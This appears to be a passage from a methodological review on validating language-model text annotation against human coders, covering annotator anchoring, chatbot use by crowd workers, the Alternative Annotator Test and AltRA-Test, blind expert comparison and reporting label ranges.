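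Some studies have found little anchoring. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing the labels. Doing so took about 50% longer, so they went back to seeing the labels for the next 160 fragments. Two people and 40 fragments are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

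*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) concerns FrameNet, a scheme for marking the situations that words describe. It reports that the model's suggestions had only a minor influence on the annotators, who edited about 65% of the final annotation sets and created another 17.5% from scratch. People may be more likely to keep checking suggestions when so many need repair.

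The *WhoSaidIt* project avoided the problem by showing annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own first judgement. A team that does this should keep both the first and the revised labels, so that it can score the model against the first set and use the revised set to study the texts.

### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Coders can also use a model's suggestions without telling the researcher. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported widespread use of language models among Mechanical Turk workers who were summarising medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 Prolific workers used one on a similar task in July 2023. Chatbots are an obvious tool for summarising, so these figures are weak evidence of how often coders use them to choose labels.

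The best estimate now comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a task. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, and that share did not detectably rise over the period.

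About 68% of the workers had done this at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Roughly half of those submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, the form labels take. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended answers, and workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, since three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since people who rarely use ChatGPT were left out.

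Most of the higher estimates give the share of participants who used a chatbot in one study with open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found typing patterns consistent with AI help or other outsourcing in about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. In a June 2026 pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to write responses or pick multiple-choice answers.

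The platform matters more than any of these differences. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two sites in summer 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

Programs that complete whole studies with no person involved are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that they made up 1% or less of respondents everywhere except Mechanical Turk, where it flagged 11% to 16%, most of which looked more like older bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that study, and outside researchers cannot check its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests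 for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

If 1% of one coder's labels were copies of the tested model's answers, the model in the first example would score 74.8% against that coder instead of 74.5%. If 83.7% were copies, it would score about 96%. Both figures are worst cases, because they assume that the workers consult the model under test. Xu and Malkin's flagged participants also did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% against 91% correct), so some of them may have clicked through such questions carelessly, which would make their labels noisy rather than machine-made. Even on Prolific, one heavy model user among five coders could supply a fifth of a small project's labels.

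Researchers have few reliable ways to notice when annotators use a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers written by a model. Nearly two thirds of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of model use. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower; their median time was about 10 minutes, against 6 for the others. The other common sign is writing style, which can't be checked when annotators only give labels.

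*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether workers copied their labels from a model. The researcher has a model label the same posts and looks, for example, only at those it calls political. Workers who copied a similar model will have called nearly all of these posts political, with a few exceptions scattered at random, while workers who read the posts will tend to pick out the same exceptions. The method raises a worker's score when their label matches another worker's label for the same post. It lowers the score when their label matches another worker's label for a different post that the model labelled the same way, so workers who copied score about zero.

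In simulations on two sets of subjective labels, this method was the most robust of those compared. It works only where people notice things that the model misses. If the model labelled every post correctly, careful workers would always agree with it and also earn zero.

### Reference labels made by models alone

Some benchmarks leave the coders out. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, introduces ContentBench, which tests whether cheap models can sort short posts about academic research into genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral questions and procedural statements. Haman built the reference in three steps:

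1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, half each, with instructions to make them easy for a person to interpret and hard for a model to classify.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each labelled every post. A post stayed only if all three gave the same label.
3. Haman read all 1,000 remaining posts with their labels, looking for obvious mismatches.

Half the posts are spread evenly over the five categories. The other half are all sarcastic critiques, chosen because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified them. In September 2025, the best cheap models matched about 97% to 99% of the labels.

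The scores do show that these models can reproduce the shared judgement of three much more expensive ones, at a cost of a few dollars for 50,000 posts. This takes some skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% of the labels on the balanced half, which is the fair comparison because the other half consists of posts it got wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, matched 76% on the balanced half and 4% on the sarcastic one. Sharing a developer with the jury models probably explains little of the success. The five top scorers came from Google and OpenAI, which also made two of the three jury models, but models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta reached more than 98%.

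Agreement among the models doesn't show how often they are right, because shared mistakes can raise the agreement score, just as they can with human coders. Haman argues that dropping the posts on which the three models disagree leaves only unambiguous ones, and that no single model can determine a label. This rule protects the reference labels from errors peculiar to one model, but not from a misreading that all three share.

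Sarcasm is a likely place for errors that ContentBench would not reveal. ContentBench treats sarcasm as lavish praise for weak evidence, as in a post that admires a trial for raising exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. But people sometimes praise weak studies sincerely. A model that labeled every such post sarcastic would do well on ContentBench but mislabel the sincere posts.

Haman's check of the labels offers limited protection because the reader saw the proposed label with each post, as in the vaccine experiment. Haman describes the check as no substitute for measuring agreement between coders, and warns against reading the scores as proof that models equal trained human teams. The scores also apply only to clear cases. The jury agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the balanced half, whereas even specialists often disagreed about the hard cases among the real political texts that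 Nakamura and colleagues used. To test the jury, several people would have to label a random sample of the posts, including the rejected ones, without seeing the jury's answers.

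## Judging a model without assuming the human labels are right

Scoring a model against reference labels takes people's answers as the standard and checks only the model's. Some researchers use comparisons that check both in the same way. In one design, they compare the model with each coder in turn on how closely each agrees with the rest of the team. In another, an expert chooses between two sets of labels without knowing who produced them. Researchers can also report a range of results instead of seeking one right label for every text.

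### The model as one more coder

A researcher who is thinking of using a model usually has an alternative, which is to recruit another coder. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide between the two. The researcher needs a random sample of texts, labels from at least three coders, and the model's labels for the same texts. Two coders would leave no group for the model to agree with, only one other person. Each coder should label at least 30 texts, and 50 to 100 are usually enough. The test then works like this:

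1. Set one coder, A, aside.
2. For each text, find the share of the remaining coders who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as A.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's share is at least as high as the model's. Both get a point for a tie.
4. Divide each total by the number of texts. Calderon and colleagues call the results advantage probabilities.
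5. Use a t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than A's result minus a margin, ε, which allows for the model being much cheaper.
6. Repeat this for every coder, and correct for having run several related tests.
7. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The suggested margin is 0.2 for expert coders, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

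Suppose A, B and C each label 100 posts as political or not. Where B and C disagree, A and the model each match exactly one of them whatever they answer, so those posts are always ties. Only posts on which B and C agree, and A and the model differ, can separate A from the model. Say there are 13 of these, and A sides with B and C on 10 of them and the model on 3. The model's advantage probability is 0.90 and A's is 0.97. The test statistic is

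t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is A's lead (0.07), n is the number of posts, and s is the standard deviation of the post-by-post differences, here 0.36. With a margin of 0.15, t is −2.25, which is significant, so the model wins against A. If the results for B and C are similar, it passes.

With the crowd workers' margin of 0.1, t is −0.84 and the model fails. The same labels therefore justify replacing students but not crowd workers, because students cost more and so have a wider margin. The margin is widest for experts, so a model can pass while falling further short of them than of any other group, even though the researcher trusts their judgement most.

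Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now obsolete. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied a lot within a single dataset. In describing images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

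They also varied the margin for four of the models. The models passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. A researcher should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results and explain the choice.

### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass by giving the most common answer. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of them the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave the top score most of the time. Its advantage probability on that question was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models, yet across the whole dataset its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the texts when the labels are this unbalanced.

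A researcher could also help a model pass by choosing weak coders. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe their coders, report how much the coders agreed, and use a smaller margin when agreement is low.

The test doesn't assume that any one coder is right, but it does assume that the group is. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model, by the test's own measure, is one that always gives the majority label. A model that is right where most coders are wrong loses points for it. In the earlier example, a fifth of the texts mislead coders, who get 60% of those and 3.75% of the others wrong. Two models tested against three such coders would score as follows:

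| | True accuracy | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model that is always right | 100% | 0.96 |
| Model that gets every misleading text wrong and the rest right | 80% | 0.99 |

Both models would pass, but a researcher who chose between them by advantage probability, as Calderon and colleagues recommend, would pick the worse one.

### When each text has different coders

On crowdsourcing sites, a worker may label only a few texts, so there is no fixed team to leave people out of. Calderon and Dror helped develop a second test, *AltRA-Test*, for this case. The researcher draws a random sample of the texts, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. The researcher then swaps one of the three for the model's label, calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap, and repeats the whole process several hundred times. The model passes when alpha falls by less than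 a set margin, or not at all, in at least 95% of the samples. The default margin is a tenth of the disagreement among the people, so if their alpha is 0.60, it may drop to 0.56 with the model's labels included.

The experiments covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, the number rises to 95, though part of that gain may be luck because each model has more chances to pass. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of those four, about loneliness, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and no model kept it above 0.61.

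The right answers were known for one image dataset, on which the average person was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right, but little evidence that it works on questions where most people make the same mistake. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot detect errors a model shares with its human coders.

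A model that passes against all the coders together can also match some groups of them poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of coders. When the researchers repeated the test in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx coders. The test is also unreliable when human agreement is very low, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once human alpha was below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

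### Two sets of labels and a blind expert

To find out whether a group of annotators is wrong, someone outside the group has to read the texts. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with 2,560 messages from educators who used an AI tool for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several. Three people who had studied education did three rounds of practice and discussion before coding on their own. Five models labelled the same messages, using definitions the coders had written.

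The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of codes for a message by dividing the number of codes in both sets by the number in either. If a coder chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and a model chose only "Grading", the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap between two coders was about 0.52 on the messages that several of them had coded, while the average between a coder and a model was 0.30. By the usual reasoning, the models were much worse than people.

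An education researcher with a doctorate and school teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, then judged 855 pairs of code sets. The two sets in each pair coded the same message and appeared in random order with their sources hidden. The expert could prefer either set, or call both or neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%). Allowing for sampling error, the expert's true rate of preferring human coding is between 47% and 56%.

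That near-tie is an average over good and bad models.

| Model | Average overlap with the coders | Expert preferred the model to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The expert preferred the top three models to the human coders in 55% of cases and the other two in 39%, so the overall result depended on which models were included. The top three were also the models that overlapped most with the coders. Agreement with the coders was therefore a fair guide to which models were better, although it made all of them look much worse than the coders.

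Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight sources, human and machine, with the Bradley–Terry model, which is a way of turning pairwise choices into a single scale. Each source i has a strength s, and the probability that the expert prefers source i to source j is

1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, including those between two models and between two people. Claude Opus had a strength of 0.351 and the best coder 0.288, which means the expert would choose Claude Opus over that coder about 52% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-4o, at −0.524, would lose to that coder about 69% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above two of the three coders. The method assumes that each source's strength is the same for every kind of message, which was not true here.

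### Codes on which the expert sided with the models

Liu and colleagues counted how often the expert agreed with a code that appeared in only one of the two sets.

| Code | When a model had used it | When a person had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 56% | 32% |
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
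| Tiered scaffolding (support adapted to pupils' levels) | 27% | 86% |
| Summative assessments | 21% | 75% |

The codes for English language arts and lesson planning matter most to the argument because the coders had agreed on them about as well as on the codebook as a whole, with overlaps of 0.48 and 0.50. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow a reading of these codes. In all, they list 12 codes for which they would prefer a model's labels and 15 that still need human coders, mostly because the teacher's purpose is implied rather than stated.

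I would treat the claim about a mistaken human consensus with caution. An overlap of 0.5 on a code means that both coders gave it to only half of the messages that at least one of them gave it to, which is hardly a consensus. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose because of the other codes in its set. The typical code also had only about 18 such cases.

The coders had also kept a record of how they settled borderline cases, and the expert had not been part of those discussions. If the coders had agreed on a narrow rule for lesson planning, the expert may have rejected labels that correctly followed it. The expert's choice would then show that the models' reading was reasonable, but not that the coders had misapplied their own definition.

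The results depend on one expert judge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A careless judge would push every result towards 50%. If the expert on reflection prefers one source in 60% of pairs, but a fifth of the recorded answers are mistakes, the recorded figure would be 56%. The expert was clearly not guessing, since the models' results ranged from 37% to 59%, but the near-tie between people and models could also come from noise in the expert's answers. Showing some pairs twice and recruiting a second expert would reveal how much noise there was.

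### Reporting a range

Blind judging still requires the expert to pick a better answer. Where a text has two defensible labels, Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving the question open and reporting how much it could matter. The researcher counts every ambiguous text as negative to get the lowest possible result, and then counts every one as positive to get the highest:

lowest share = clear positive texts / all texts

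highest share = (clear positive texts + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 200 of 1,000 posts are clearly political and 90 are ambiguous, the share of political posts is between 20% and 29%.

Reading every text to decide whether it is ambiguous would defeat the purpose of using a model. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement among several models as a first guess, and correct it with a random sample that a person has checked. Suppose models label 10,000 posts, and most of the models call 2,500 of them political. The models disagree noticeably on 800 posts, including 350 of those 2,500. Treating the 800 as ambiguous gives a range of 21.5% to 29.5% for the share of posts that are political.

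A person then checks 500 posts chosen at random, so each one stands for 20. The person finds 20 ambiguous posts on which the models had agreed, 8 of which the models had labelled political. The person also finds 15 posts with a clear answer on which the models had disagreed, 5 of which are political. The estimated number of ambiguous posts therefore rises by (20 − 15) × 20, to 900, and the estimated number of clearly political posts falls by (8 − 5) × 20, to 2,090. The corrected range is 20.9% to 29.9%. Because the correction rests on 35 posts, the margin of error is roughly 1.4 points at the bottom of the range and 1.8 at the top.

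The basic method assumes that the labels on clear texts are right, though Nakamura and colleagues also give a version that relaxes this. If all the models misread a text in the same way, the error would go unnoticed unless the person checking the sample catches it. Someone also has to decide which texts are ambiguous. Marking a clear text as ambiguous only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

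If 40% of the texts are ambiguous, the range is too wide to be useful, and the codebook needs more work. Ranges can also make comparisons look more uncertain than they are. Suppose 20% to 29% of one outlet's posts are political and 26% to 35% of another's. The ranges overlap, but the first outlet could be the more political one only if most of its ambiguous posts counted as political and few of the second's did. If the ambiguous posts in both outlets are mostly about stadium disputes, any one rule would treat them alike and leave the second outlet ahead.

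### Whether human labels should come first

These methods grew out of a dispute about what to conclude when a person and a model disagree. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models on quality alone, and cite Bisbee and Spirling's 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. The study of politicians' tweets supports this view, since GPT-4 outperformed the experts' combined vote.

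Human labels have no stable replacement as the standard. If the newest model took their place, the standard would change several times a year. Bisbee and Spirling (2025) counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025 in *No Big Deal*, the slides for an earlier talk, and asked whether researchers always need the most advanced model.

Other researchers hold that a model's labels must be validated against people's on every task. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions drawn from the labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues take the study as evidence that a model can be consistent but biased and still score as reliable on standard measures.

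They also object that this literature, like the more optimistic work, treats human labels as the standard, so some of the 31% may be cases where the people were wrong. But Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher could make almost any result look statistically significant by rewording the prompt a few times. That finding doesn't depend on human labels, because if two wordings of the same instructions lead to opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong.

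Models can also disagree with one another enough to change a study's results. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score occupations' exposure to AI using the same rules. Agreement was as low as 57%, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but insignificant with another's.

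*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) gives economists a framework for using model labels in their estimates. In an earlier version (2024), they warn that the only remedy for errors in those labels is to collect validation data and model the errors. They advise projects that can't meet their conditions "don't". The remedy's weakness is that the validation data may also be wrong, as in the study of television advertisements.

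In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Nakamura and colleagues still want each project to check its models against several people, and *AltRA-Test* also recommends validating models task by task. They still disagree about whether the human label should win by default when it differs from the model's. The evidence is against that default where the coders are no more reliable than the model.

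Researchers define the concept they are studying, so they still have to judge whether the labels fit it, even if a model labels more accurately than they do. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that validity and robustness matter more as human-coded gold standards become less secure. Researchers can check robustness by repeating the analysis with labels from several models and from people, and reporting any conclusion that changes.
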